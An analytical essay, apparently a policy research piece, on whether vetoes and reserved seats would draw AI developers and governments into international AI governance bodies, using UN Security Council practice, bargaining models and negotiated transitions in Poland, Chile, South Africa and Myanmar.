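AI companies and governments have several reasons to be wary of a shared body, and a guaranteed role deals with some of them much better than others.

A veto effectively addresses the fear of being outvoted. A reserved seat without a veto helps less, but it may be enough for a developer that mainly worries about competitors writing the rules. The developer would see drafts early and could explain why a requirement suited one company's models and not another's.

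Secrets are harder to protect by voting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. A country with a veto could reject intrusive inspection procedures, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to AI chips at first, and anyone with that access might learn something valuable however the Council votes. Technical safeguards that confirm how chips are being used without revealing a developer's methods would help more than another vote.

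A seat does almost nothing to reduce a leader's fear of losing the race to a rival that doesn't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. To reassure a leader, an agreement would need to include its rivals and detect cheating. A company such as Meta, whose chief executive doubts that coordination is necessary, has little reason to join for a seat.

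The value of staying out also depends on how dangerous a government thinks the race is. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong. Suppose a government values its lead at 85 and a catastrophe at 0, and believes that joining would remove the risk. At a 25% risk, staying out is worth about 64, so a veto that guaranteed the government at least 65 would bring it in. At 10%, staying out is worth 76.5, and the government would join with a veto only if it expected to disagree with the majority less than about a quarter of the time. New evidence about the danger could therefore affect its decision as much as a change in the voting rules.

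### Why the United States might join an AGI project

Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project lists five benefits that could persuade the United States to join:

- Other countries would share the cost. The largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which could be politically difficult for one government to fund.
- The project could recruit foreign researchers who would be reluctant to help the United States dominate AGI alone.
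- Some of the best American researchers might also prefer an international project to a purely national one, and be more willing to accept its strict security.
- Partners could put the project first in line for advanced chips, expand production and refuse to supply countries that were not in good standing.
- The project's checks and balances would make it harder for one person or group to take too much power.

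Only the last of these reasons depends directly on the voting rules, and it gets weaker as the American share of the votes grows. The others are reasons to want partners. Forethought considers an American majority politically necessary, but its own list suggests that the United States would gain a good deal even if it joined on less favourable terms.

The list also includes threats. Besides withholding chip equipment, the allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or build a rival project, much as European countries built Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. In an extreme case, some countries might threaten cyber attacks or military strikes on data centres. Economic threats are easier to believe, because allies that depend on the United States for security would hesitate to attack it. Forethought thinks the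 threats may not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most decisions. But they would need to be more credible if it had to give up more control.

The strength of these arguments depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is a relatively strong reason to cooperate. If they expect AI to improve itself extremely quickly, they might pay almost anything to stay ahead, but other countries would also be more willing to carry out drastic threats. Forethought thinks the first outlook is more likely, but that governments are more likely to create an international project under the second.

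### Whether leaders would join without a veto

The United States already belongs to important organisations in which it has no veto over ordinary decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and its board decides by majority or, on some questions, by two-thirds. The United States also stayed in Intelsat after losing its guaranteed veto in 1973. In ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, it has 9.1% of the votes, but the budget, new members and amendments need unanimity. ITER's arrangement might suit an AI project better than giving one country a majority of the votes, because it would protect each partner on a few important questions without giving any partner control over the rest.

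None of these bodies requires as much of its members as an AI halt would. The IAEA can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations, but it cannot act against a state directly. Losing a vote would harm a country much more if the council could stop its largest training runs. If being outvoted were worth 0 instead of 20 to the state in the original example, it would join only if its chance of being outvoted was at most one in four, not one in three. A veto is therefore easier to justify in a body that could order a leading state or developer to give up something it values highly than in one that shares information or sets voluntary standards.

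A company's home government can use the law to make staying out of the standards body less attractive, for example by closing its market to models the body has not approved. Reserved seats therefore matter as an inducement mainly where joining is voluntary, as in SAFA.

An exit right could replace a veto in some of these bodies, but it protects members less well in AI than in trade. A country that leaves a trade agreement can raise its tariffs again, but one that leaves an AI agreement can't take back secrets that inspectors have learned or recover the months its developers paused while someone else cheated. The remaining members worry instead that the strongest country could leave as soon as it thought it could win alone.

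Daßler and colleagues suggest giving rising and declining powers special vetoes or positions on an organisation's staff, while adding penalties for powerful members that leave. In an AI body, the penalty might be losing access to the other members' chips and chip-making equipment. That would discourage a leader from leaving until it could make its own.

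## How a veto protects its holder, and what can limit it

A developer or state that joins a governing body because it gets a veto can keep using that veto after it has lost its lead. It can keep old rules in place, gain a little more each time the members bargain, and refuse to give up the veto, often without having to vote.

### Keeping the default in place

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, their preferences move further apart, and each group becomes more united. Tsebelis developed the theory to compare presidents, parliaments and coalitions, but the same reasoning applies to a board that regulates AI.

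Suppose a board sets the strictness of its rules on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban on new models). The default is 2. One developer would prefer 3, a majority of the board would prefer 8, and everyone favours whichever option is closer to their own preference. Without a veto, the board adopts 8. If the developer has a veto, it can keep the default by blocking any rule it likes less. A rule at 4 is as far from 3 as the default is, so the developer will accept 4 but nothing stricter. The board therefore adopts 4, which is two points stricter than the default instead of six.

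The rule at 4 then becomes the new default. If an accident later convinces the majority that 10 is the right level, the developer can still refuse anything above 4.

How much the developer gives up depends on how much it dislikes the default:

| Default | What the developer will accept | Result if the majority makes the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Only 3 | 3 |
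| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Anything | 8 |

If the developer wants some regulation, a body that starts with no rules can therefore end up with stricter ones than a body that starts with weak rules. Companies that agree on voluntary standards before a regulator exists, as the founders of SAFA hope to do, might set the default close to what they want, which would make any veto they later received more valuable to them.

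The number of vetoes matters less than the preferences of the most reluctant holder. A second developer with a veto and a preference for 2.5 would accept nothing above 3, and a third that preferred the existing rule would block every change. But a new veto holder that preferred 6 would make no difference, because it would accept everything the first developer accepts.

Now suppose nobody may train a large model without the board's approval, so the default is 10. A cautious member with a veto prefers 8 and will accept anything from 6 to 10, so the developer has to bargain and can get nothing looser than 6. Giving the developer a veto too would hardly help it, since using that veto would leave the ban in place. A veto's effect therefore depends as much on what it applies to as on who holds it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on this kind of default, which is why its American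 and Chinese vetoes help keep the halt in force.

A veto can also end a mandate that needs periodic renewal. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on Western Sahara that had eleven votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. The mandate of the UN mission there was due to expire the next day. Russia had proposed a one-year extension without changes, but only three members voted for it. The mission lost its mandate even though both drafts would have renewed it. Le Reporter's *Sahara marocain* (2026) reports that the European Union's ambassador later complained of an abrupt end with no proper transition. An AI inspectorate that needed a new mandate every year would face the same danger from any member with a veto.

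Governments have sometimes reversed a default on purpose. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" clause, meant to restore UN sanctions automatically if Iran broke the deal, without giving any Security Council member a chance to veto them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia and China could not block this, but they deny that the sanctions are legally valid, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. In September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitored the sanctions. The vote was eleven to two, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

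The clause protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring. An AI agreement that restored limits automatically after a violation would also need to keep its inspectors in place automatically.

### Winning a little more each round

*Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models a committee that bargains repeatedly. Three members divide a fixed sum in each round, and one of them has a veto. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if the veto holder and at least one other member support it. If it fails, the previous round's division applies again.

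The veto holder needs only one partner, so it can leave the other member with nothing. That member will then settle for very little in a later round. Suppose the committee has 60 tokens, of which the veto holder has 30, Ann has 30 and Ben has none. When the veto holder next makes a proposal, it offers Ben part of Ann's share and takes the rest. In Nunnari's main solution, the least Ben will accept is:

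δ / (3 − 2δ) × Ann's share

δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much members care about future rounds. If δ is 0.75, Ben asks for half of Ann's share. He gets 15 tokens, and the veto holder's share rises to 45. At its next turn, the veto holder can win Ann back with 7.5 tokens and keep 52.5. If δ is 0.5, Ben asks for only a quarter of Ann's share, and the veto holder reaches 52.5 in one step.

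When Ann or Ben makes the proposal, they can take each other's tokens but not the veto holder's, because the veto holder would refuse. The veto holder's share therefore cannot fall without its consent, and over time it approaches all 60 tokens. Patient members slow this process but don't stop it, because they know that each concession will weaken them later and so demand more for their votes. A veto holder may accept a temporary cut to break up an equal division if the new division leaves one of the others with nothing.

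Nunnari tested these predictions on 96 students at the University of California San Diego, in eight sessions between November 2012 and February 2013. The students formed committees of three, and each round's 60 tokens were worth $2. A computer chose the first division at random. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a 75% chance of continuing in the "patient" sessions and 50% in the "impatient" ones.

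| Division of the 60 tokens | Main prediction for the next round | Share of outcomes (patient / impatient) | How often it lasted another round (patient / impatient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto holder has at least 40 | Almost always lasts | 36% / 43% | 98% / 97% |
| Everyone has at least 15 | Ends at once | 23% / 15% | 80% / 55% |
| The other two share, veto holder gets little | Ends at once | 4% / 2% | 67% / 29% |

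The veto holder's average share rose from round to round, more slowly in the patient sessions, as Nunnari had predicted. But divisions that gave everyone a reasonable share lasted much longer than predicted, and patient committees kept them four times out of five.

Nunnari's mathematics may explain part of this. When δ is above about 0.68, as it was in the patient sessions, the game has other solutions in which a division that gives everyone something can last. The students may also have thought that equal shares were fair. The games averaged only four rounds in the patient sessions and two in the others, so we can't tell from them whether such restraint would survive years of bargaining.

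As a remedy, Nunnari considers barring the veto holder from making proposals. In the model, a veto holder that can never propose keeps its original share and gains no more. If it has even a small chance of proposing, it still ends up with nearly everything, but later. The students did not play a version with this restriction, so only theory supports the remedy. For AI, it suggests that a developer with a veto should not help draft rules. That would also rule out lending its employees to the drafting staff, as Thomas suggests.

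In Nunnari's model, members without vetoes still lose everything in the long run when a larger committee has several veto holders. This version of the model assumes, for simplicity, that only veto holders can make proposals. If this result carried over to a council led by the United States and China, third countries could not count on either rival to protect them from the other.

The model assumes that whatever one member gains, another loses. It therefore applies more to dividing an AI project's profits, computing power or senior posts than to a safety rule that could benefit everyone.

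### Judging its own case

A veto is hardest to remove when its holder can also veto the removal. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly. Two-thirds of the member states must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the five can therefore block an amendment that would take away its veto.

Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) predicts that the veto will last in its current form for the foreseeable future. Governments have discussed Council reform in a standing forum since 2009, and in 2024 they promised to intensify their efforts to agree on the veto's future. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, some states warned that naming permanent members too rigidly might stop the organisation from adapting when power shifted. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the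 veto's opponents that defeating it would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

Forethought's AGI project would have a similar problem, because the United States could block any amendment to the project's treaty. Before the treaty took effect, the other members could demand a sunset clause or a provision letting a large majority amend the voting rules without American consent, but either demand might lead the United States to stay out.

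Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a permanent member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which it is a party, but the member can still veto sanctions or force against itself. Article 27 also does not specify who decides whether a member is a party to a dispute or whether a draft resolution concerns peaceful settlement. In 1945, some states argued against allowing any veto over peaceful settlement.

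Security Council Report lists "resuscitating" this duty among its options for reform, which suggests that the duty has largely fallen out of use. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on its own war in Ukraine. One reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and the other called for an end to the conflict.

An AI standards board could adopt a stronger recusal rule. A governor who worked for a developer would have no vote on an audit finding, penalty or exemption concerning that developer, and the government supervisor would settle disputes over who had to abstain. The recusal rule would be harder to apply when the board voted on general rules. A limit on one training method might affect a single company without naming it, and every other developer on the board would benefit from the restriction on its competitor.

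In a council of two, the abstention rule would leave the decision to the accuser. If the United States suspected China of a secret training run, China would have to abstain and the United States would decide alone. An independent panel would need to hear such cases, and both countries would need to agree in advance to accept its findings.

### Influence without a vote cast

From the founding of the United Nations to the end of 2025, permanent members used the veto 320 times on 264 texts. The Soviet Union and Russia account for 155 of these vetoes, the United States for 94, the United Kingdom for 30, China for 21 and France for 18. The other two took place in private meetings about choosing a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged them.

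These counts leave out texts that nobody put to a vote because a veto seemed certain. In the earlier example, the majority knows the developer will refuse anything above 4, so it proposes 4 and the developer votes yes. The minutes would show a unanimous board and no vetoes, although the threat of a veto had kept the rule four points below what the majority wanted. Britain and France have not cast a veto since around the end of the Cold War. That may reflect restraint, but they would also have little need to veto if an ally's veto or the threat of their own stopped the texts they disliked.

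Security Council Report raises the option of documenting these "pocket vetoes". An AI body could publish the first draft of each rule next to the final one and note who asked for each change. Members might then lobby the staff before they write the first draft, but that would be harder than making a quiet threat just before a vote.

A veto over admissions and appointments lets its holder influence later decisions that it cannot veto. Of the 96 vetoes the Soviet Union cast during the Cold War, 37 blocked applications for UN membership. The Soviet government worried that the General Assembly, where it had no veto, leaned towards the West. In April 2024 the United States vetoed a draft resolution on admitting Palestine.

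The industry governors on Thomas's board could use their veto over new independent governors in much the same way. Letting the supervisor choose from the shortlist after a deadline would weaken that veto. Giving senior officials a single long term would also help, because they would not need a veto holder's approval to be reappointed.

### Making veto holders explain themselves

The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), a resolution proposed by Liechtenstein and adopted in April 2022, requires the Assembly to debate the situation behind every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The debate cannot overturn the veto. The country that cast the veto is invited to speak first.

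According to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, since updated), permanent members had used the veto on 20 occasions under this rule by the end of August 2026. The Assembly debated fourteen of these and dealt with the other six in emergency sessions. It adopted no resolutions in the debates and some in the emergency sessions, but it cannot compel a permanent member to obey them.

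The UN General Assembly's April 2026 debate on the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was typical in that the Assembly heard explanations for the veto, but the veto stood. Russia said the draft resolution it and China had vetoed would have given "carte blanche" to further aggression, while the United States accused the two of shielding Iran (Anews, *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto*, 2026).

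Supporters hope that having to explain a veto in public will make countries use it less, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. The evidence for this is weak. United Nations University's table shows vetoes on six occasions in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in 2025, and there were at least three more in 2026, including those on Iran and Western Sahara. The rule might have caused the fall after 2024, or governments might have put forward fewer texts that they expected to be vetoed.

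The rule's effect is also hard to judge because vetoes began increasing long before it existed. Permanent members vetoed 37 texts in the ten years to 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. Many of the later vetoes concerned Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, where the permanent members probably cared more about the outcome than about avoiding an uncomfortable debate.

Delegates who reviewed the rule in 2025 said it had brought more scrutiny and given countries outside the Council a stronger voice, but many wanted to go further (United Nations, *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*). The president of the Assembly had earlier asked members how to make the debates more binding (Global Issues, *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine*, 2025). In September 2025 the Assembly asked its president to add recommendations for action to the summary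 of each debate.

Such a rule might work better on companies than on permanent members. A developer that blocked a test for dangerous capabilities would have to defend the decision to customers, investors and a government that could regulate it. But it could claim that its real reasons were trade secrets, so an independent official would need to review them in confidence. Because only a cast veto leads to a debate, the rule also gives holders more reason to threaten a veto instead of casting one.

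### Vetoes that only delay or cover a few subjects

A veto that expires after a fixed time gives its holder less bargaining power. If a developer could delay a rule for only 60 days and the rule was likely to last five years, the others would lose about 3% of the rule's useful life by waiting. They would have little reason to accept a rule half as good for them just to avoid the delay. European governments had roughly this power on some questions under Intelsat's first rules, but Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so its record does not show how much the power to delay was worth to the Europeans.

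Delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly. At the rate of improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, if lowering a limit on training were delayed by six months, developers could by then do the equivalent of about 1.7 times as much training under the old limit as they could at the start. A delaying veto would be especially harmful if it covered approvals for rivals' models, because a two-month delay might give a developer enough time to release its own model first.

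A veto can also slow decisions that it does not stop. The dissertation *Essays on veto bargaining games* describes laboratory committees that divided a sum of money once, with the sum shrinking by either 5% or 50% if a proposal failed. Committees in which one member had a veto took longer to agree than those without one.

A veto can also be limited to certain subjects, but this works only if someone other than the holder decides what those subjects cover. The UN Charter's exception for procedural questions is weak because it lacks this safeguard. A developer might, for instance, receive a veto over inspection methods that would expose its trade secrets, with an independent official deciding whether a method qualified. The board could then set safety tests at 8 while the developer kept the protection it needed most.

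Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a limited veto for people who want to stop harmful uses of AI. Committees that include members of the communities at risk could block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. They could use the veto only on set grounds, such as credible military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or violations of international law. The proposal includes an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation. It would not need a new treaty, because universities could add the veto to their licences and funders could make it a condition of grants.

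Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a simple model. When six actors share responsibility and each coordinates with the next 95% of the time, enforceable responsibility in the model is about 13%. With a veto, it is 100%, but only because the researchers assume that figure. The model therefore explains why shared responsibility might fail, but it does not test whether a veto would do better.

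The best precedent for the committees Sahoo and colleagues propose is the review board that must approve medical research on people before it starts. The board can refuse a study outright, but it cannot control what others later do with the findings, and its own institution may pressure it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests could also capture their committees.

Sahoo and colleagues also warn that powerful actors may use vetoes to shield themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country to the Security Council for breaking nuclear rules, but a permanent member can then veto sanctions against itself or an ally. An AI inspectorate that depended on the Council for enforcement would have the same weakness. Sahoo and colleagues want AI governance to include safeguards against this, but they do not specify any. Barring members from voting in their own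 case would be an obvious start, but they could still protect their allies.

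## Protected powers in negotiated transitions, and how they ended

The permanent members of the Security Council have kept their veto since 1945. Generals and ruling parties that negotiated their way out of power have often lost their guarantees much sooner. Poland's Communists lost control of the government within months of reserving most of the seats in the lower house, and South Africa's National Party left a cabinet in which it was entitled to seats. Chile's army kept most of its privileges for fifteen years. Myanmar's army still held its reserved seats when it seized full control of the government in 2021.

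### Why outgoing rulers want guarantees

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the standard account of pacts in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), which drew on cases from southern Europe and Latin America. The leaders who exchange guarantees in a pact often bargain in private, and they limit what voters can decide later. O'Donnell and Schmitter therefore saw pacts as an undemocratic way of moving towards democracy. They thought a pact usually improved the odds of reaching democracy, though not every transition needed one.

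Linz and Stepan describe the bargaining as a game with four players, because each side has moderates and hard-liners. Moderates in the regime need enough independence to negotiate over a long period, while moderates in the opposition need an organisation and loyal followers. Both must restrain their own hard-liners. A pact is impossible where a dictator runs the state as his personal property, since nobody around him has the standing to bargain. A signed pact can still fail if the leaders' followers reject its terms.

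Armies have a particular reason to negotiate because, as Linz and Stepan point out, officers see the army as a permanent part of the state, with interests that outlast any government. If governing starts to endanger the army, its officers may press the ruling generals to step down, and demand reserved domains in return for giving up power. The army can demand less when it faces a serious threat or the democratic parties are strong.

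A new majority might break its promises once it controls the state. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) reports two arguments about this risk. Barbara Geddes argued that pacts explain little about most transitions because nobody can enforce them afterwards. James Fearon argued that a minority that expects to grow weaker may do better to fight at once than to accept constitutional guarantees it can't rely on.

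In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Albertus and Menaldo reply that outgoing rulers can protect themselves by imposing a constitution before the first free election. Opponents may all dislike a clause but disagree about what should replace it, and they usually need a large majority to change it. A government that ignores one constitutional promise also makes other groups worry that it will ignore the promises protecting them. Finally, an open breach of the constitution gives the army and its allies a clear signal to act together. Valenzuela thinks the threat of a coup matters most. He argues that reserved domains could not survive for long if nobody feared one, and that each successful threat encourages the army to make another.

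Valenzuela warns that an elected government may last for years only because it avoids challenging the army, so stability alone is a poor sign of success. In *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, Linz and Stepan consider a transition incomplete while reserved domains keep an elected government from deciding policy in many important areas. They call democracy secure once it is "the only game in town", meaning that no major group tries to overthrow it and people expect to settle even severe crises under its rules.

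### How long inherited constitutions last

Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66%, the new democracy inherited a constitution written under dictatorship. Democracies later amended or replaced 50 of the 80 constitutions. Eight countries returned to dictatorship before changing theirs, and the other 22 constitutions were still unamended in 2006.

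These figures show that authoritarian constitutions often survive, but not that generals or ruling parties bargained for each of them. Mexico's 2000 transition is on the list because the country kept its 1917 constitution. The total also depends on how researchers classify governments. *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, by Fearon and Francois, uses a different classification and finds inherited constitutions in 37 of 77 transitions between 1946 and 2004, or 48%.

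The death of the former dictator seems to make reform easier. Albertus and Menaldo estimate that the rate at which democracies amend or replace an inherited constitution is about two and a half times as high afterwards. They think this is because personal posts and immunities expire with their holders, and the old regime's supporters then find it harder to coordinate. In support of this, they find no such effect after the death of a leader who held office only briefly to organise elections. An economic slump also makes reform more likely, but only once the dictator is dead.

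The count includes minor amendments, and the results are somewhat weaker when Albertus and Menaldo count only major ones. Poland and Chile don't fit the pattern, because both made their main reforms while the former dictator was alive. The data don't include South Africa or Myanmar's recent transition.

### Poland: a majority that depended on allies

In April 1989 Poland's Communist government and Solidarity, the opposition movement that had grown out of a trade union, signed the Round Table Agreement. It reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house, 299 of 460, for the Communists and their allies. Solidarity could compete for the other 161 and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The reservation applied to one election only, and the next was to be fully free.

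In June, Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The Communists and their allies still had a large majority in the lower house, but the Communists themselves held only 173 of the reserved seats. Two smaller parties that had supported them for decades held another 103. When those parties changed sides in August, they and Solidarity had 264 seats, well over half, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became prime minister.

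Poland's Communists had reserved seats for a coalition without making sure it would hold together. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had led the regime, still became president, by a single vote, and Communists kept the defence and interior ministries in Mazowiecki's first cabinet. They also had more than a third of the lower house, enough to block constitutional amendments. Yet in December 1989 parliament removed the Communist Party's "leading role" from the constitution, and the party dissolved itself the following month. The Soviet Union had made clear it would not intervene, so the party had little force with which to defend its formal powers. The country held fully free parliamentary elections in 1991, two years ahead of schedule.

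### Chile: removal by agreement after fifteen years

Chile's military government under General Augusto Pinochet wrote its guarantees into the constitution of 1980, ten years before it handed over power. Valenzuela lists them in detail:

- Pinochet or state bodies close to his government appointed nine senators before the handover.
- Military and police commanders held four of the eight seats on a National Security Council, which could demand information from any official. Pinochet had indirectly named two of the other four members.
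- Pinochet could remain head of the army for another eight years. President Patricio Aylwin asked him to resign, and he refused.
- The military budget could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms, and much of the money came automatically from copper sales.
- Officers controlled military doctrine, intelligence and training, and elected officials had almost no say over promotions.

The most effective protection may have been the electoral system. Each district elected two members, and a list of candidates won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. If one list had 65% and another 35%, each got one seat. In 1989 the main right-wing list won about 33% of the Senate vote but 16 of the 38 elected seats (42%). With the nine appointed senators, the right had 25 of 47 seats, enough to block both ordinary laws and constitutional changes.

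The government needed the right's consent for constitutional reform, and would have needed it even without the appointed senators. Amendments required three-fifths of each house, or two-thirds on some subjects including the armed forces, so 16 of the 38 elected senators could have blocked one.

In 2005 the Chilean right consented to reforms that abolished the appointed Senate seats, gave the president the power to dismiss military commanders and reduced the National Security Council to an advisory role. By then the right had less to lose, because elected presidents had chosen some of the appointed senators and the seats no longer reliably favoured it. Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998 had also weakened him, although he lived until December 2006.

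The electoral system outlasted the appointed seats by a decade, until Congress replaced it in 2015. Its rules applied equally to every party, so the advantage it gave the right was harder to see than the one provided by nine unelected senators. A formula for dividing votes could similarly protect an AI body's founders long after the body had abolished their reserved seats.

### South Africa: a fixed term and an early exit

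South Africa's National Party had governed under apartheid, the system of white rule. The interim constitution of 1993 guaranteed any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly a proportional share of cabinet posts. A party with at least 80 seats could also name a deputy president. These rules were to lapse after five years.

Joe Slovo, a Communist Party leader and an ally of the African National Congress (ANC), had proposed such a sunset clause in 1992. He was trying to persuade his own side, since the National Party wanted permanent power-sharing. The end date therefore mainly gave the ANC a reason to accept the arrangement, and the National Party had to settle for less than it wanted.

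Albertus and Menaldo report that the deal also gave white residents a veto in local governments over policies affecting them, and that a second sunset clause protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from replacement. That clause probably made the handover safer, since it gave the people best placed to resist the new government a reason to work for it.

The National Party had less power after the 1994 election than Albertus and Menaldo suggest when they write that the cabinet had to decide by consensus and that the party in effect had a veto over the country's institutions. The interim constitution required ministers to take account of a "consensus-seeking spirit" but not to agree unanimously. The ANC won 252 seats, slightly short of the two-thirds it needed to pass a permanent constitution, so it had to find partners. The National Party won 82 seats, too few to block a constitution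 alone.

South Africa's permanent constitution of May 1996 did not extend power-sharing. The day after it was adopted, F. W. de Klerk announced that his National Party would leave the cabinet. The party had left by the end of June, almost three years before power-sharing was due to end. It hoped to do better in opposition, but its vote fell from 20% in 1994 to 7% in 1999. Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party with the same right to cabinet places, stayed in the cabinet.

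Albertus and Menaldo argue that South Africa's old elite kept much of its economic power after its political guarantees ended, and they link the country's extreme inequality to the terms of the transition. Inequality could have persisted for other reasons, including the ANC's policies and decades of unequal schooling. Either way, a sunset clause on seats does not remove advantages the holder has outside the institution.

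### Myanmar: a quarter of the seats and a coup

Myanmar's generals wrote the 2008 constitution before they allowed competitive elections. It gave the armed forces 166 of the 664 seats in parliament, exactly a quarter, and set no end date. Major amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes, so the elected members could not pass one even if all 498 of them supported it.

The commander-in-chief also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. After the National League for Democracy (NLD) won the 2015 election, it controlled most of the rest of the government. Fearon and Francois explain that the NLD could pass laws but could not carry them out in areas under military control. It could protest, propose alternatives or leave the government, but it could not make the army adopt its policies.

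In 2020 the NLD proposed cutting the military's share of seats to 15% after that year's election, then to 10% and 5% after the next two. The officers in parliament used their blocking minority to stop it. The NLD then won another landslide in November, while the army's preferred party took only 33 of the 476 elected seats.

The army alleged fraud, although election observers had found no problems large enough to change the result. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested the president and the NLD's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. A vice-president nominated by the military bloc became acting president and transferred power to the commander-in-chief under the constitution's emergency rules. The army's guaranteed role had given it both a veto and a legal pretext for the coup.

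### What might explain the difference

| | Poland | Chile | South Africa | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main guarantee | 65% of lower-house seats | Appointed senators and military autonomy | Cabinet places | 25% of seats and three ministries |
| End date | Next election | None for the Senate seats | Five years | None |
| Holder's force outside the institution | Little once Soviet support had gone | An independent army | The party lost command of the army | An independent army |
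| Could the holder or its allies block amendments? | Yes | Yes | Not the National Party alone | Yes |
| How it ended | Allies changed sides | Negotiated reform | The holder left | The holder seized power |

The two guarantees with an end date ended early and without a coup. But their holders had also lost most of their power, so the dates may have had little effect on the outcome. A sunset clause might not have restrained an army prepared to overthrow the government.

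The formal power to block amendments doesn't explain much on its own either. Poland's Communists had it and yielded within months, while Myanmar's officers used it successfully and still carried out a coup.

Chile and Myanmar are more useful to compare because both armies kept their weapons and had no date for giving up their seats. Chile's right-wing parties could win a third or more of the vote and protect many of the army's interests through ordinary politics, while Myanmar's army had no comparable party in 2020. Chile's army also relied on elected politicians to defend its privileges, who eventually came to accept reform, whereas Myanmar's officers cast the blocking votes themselves.

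Differences in scope support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Myanmar's army controlled the police through the home ministry and could use emergency rules to take over the state. Chile's army had great autonomy, but an elected president ran the interior ministry. Chile's narrower reserved powers may have left more room for civilian politics to develop, though they may also have been narrower because the army already wanted less control.

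Chile shows that protected powers without an end date can end peacefully, and South Africa shows that a former ruling party may accept temporary ones. But four cases are too few to show how often either happens or to separate causes that tend to occur together. They are also well-known cases that a researcher would notice for their dramatic endings, and they leave out countries where negotiations failed because the rulers refused every offer.

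### How far the analogy reaches AI

Like Chile's or Myanmar's army, a leading AI state has power that does not depend on a seat. If the United States lost a veto in an international AI body, it would still have its developers, data centres and armed forces. A company that lost a seat on a standards board would also keep its models, but its position is weaker than an army's, at least while its home government is willing to regulate it.

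AI companies may be closer to the wealthy businesspeople who support a transition than to the generals. *Gaming Democracy* (2013) argues that economic elites sometimes prefer democracy if they can first build in obstacles to redistribution, because a dictator may seize their property. An AI company that would welcome a regulator as protection against sudden government orders is in a similar position, and might not need a veto over every safety rule.

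The analogy between generals and leading AI developers or states is weakest on which side is gaining power. A guarantee reassures generals who fear that the new government will punish them once it is stronger. A leading developer or state would be accepting limits on power it expects to gain, so the other members would have more reason than the leader to fear a broken promise.

Fearon's problem is therefore reversed in AI, and the weaker members would need safeguards of their own, such as control over chip supplies or the divided model weights in Forethought's proposal. A bargain that gave the leader a veto and the others only a promise of future cooperation would differ from Chile's transition, in which the generals gave up government, because the leader would keep its power and continue to add to it.

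A coup can end a democracy in a day, but a government has time to respond if a company moves abroad or withholds information. An elected government could therefore defy a company's threat more safely than a military's. Defying one of the most powerful states could be much more dangerous, especially if that state could use advanced AI to gain a military advantage before others reacted.

Companies and states also don't grow old as dictators do. Pinochet's right to command the army ended in 1998, and it would have ended at his death in any case. If Albertus and Menaldo are right that the deaths of former rulers help to make reform possible, an AI body could not count on the same help. A seat held by an organisation has no natural end, so it needs an end date.

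### Why a sunset clause differs from a later vote

If a sunset clause ends a developer's veto after five years, the developer must persuade the other members to renew it. A founding document that promises only a vote after five years leaves the veto in place until enough members agree to remove it, and the developer may be able to block that vote.

In Myanmar, the National League for Democracy proposed reducing the army's share of parliamentary seats to 15%, then 10%, then 5%. If the constitution had contained this schedule from the start, the reductions would have been automatic. Because the party proposed it as a later amendment, it needed the army's consent.

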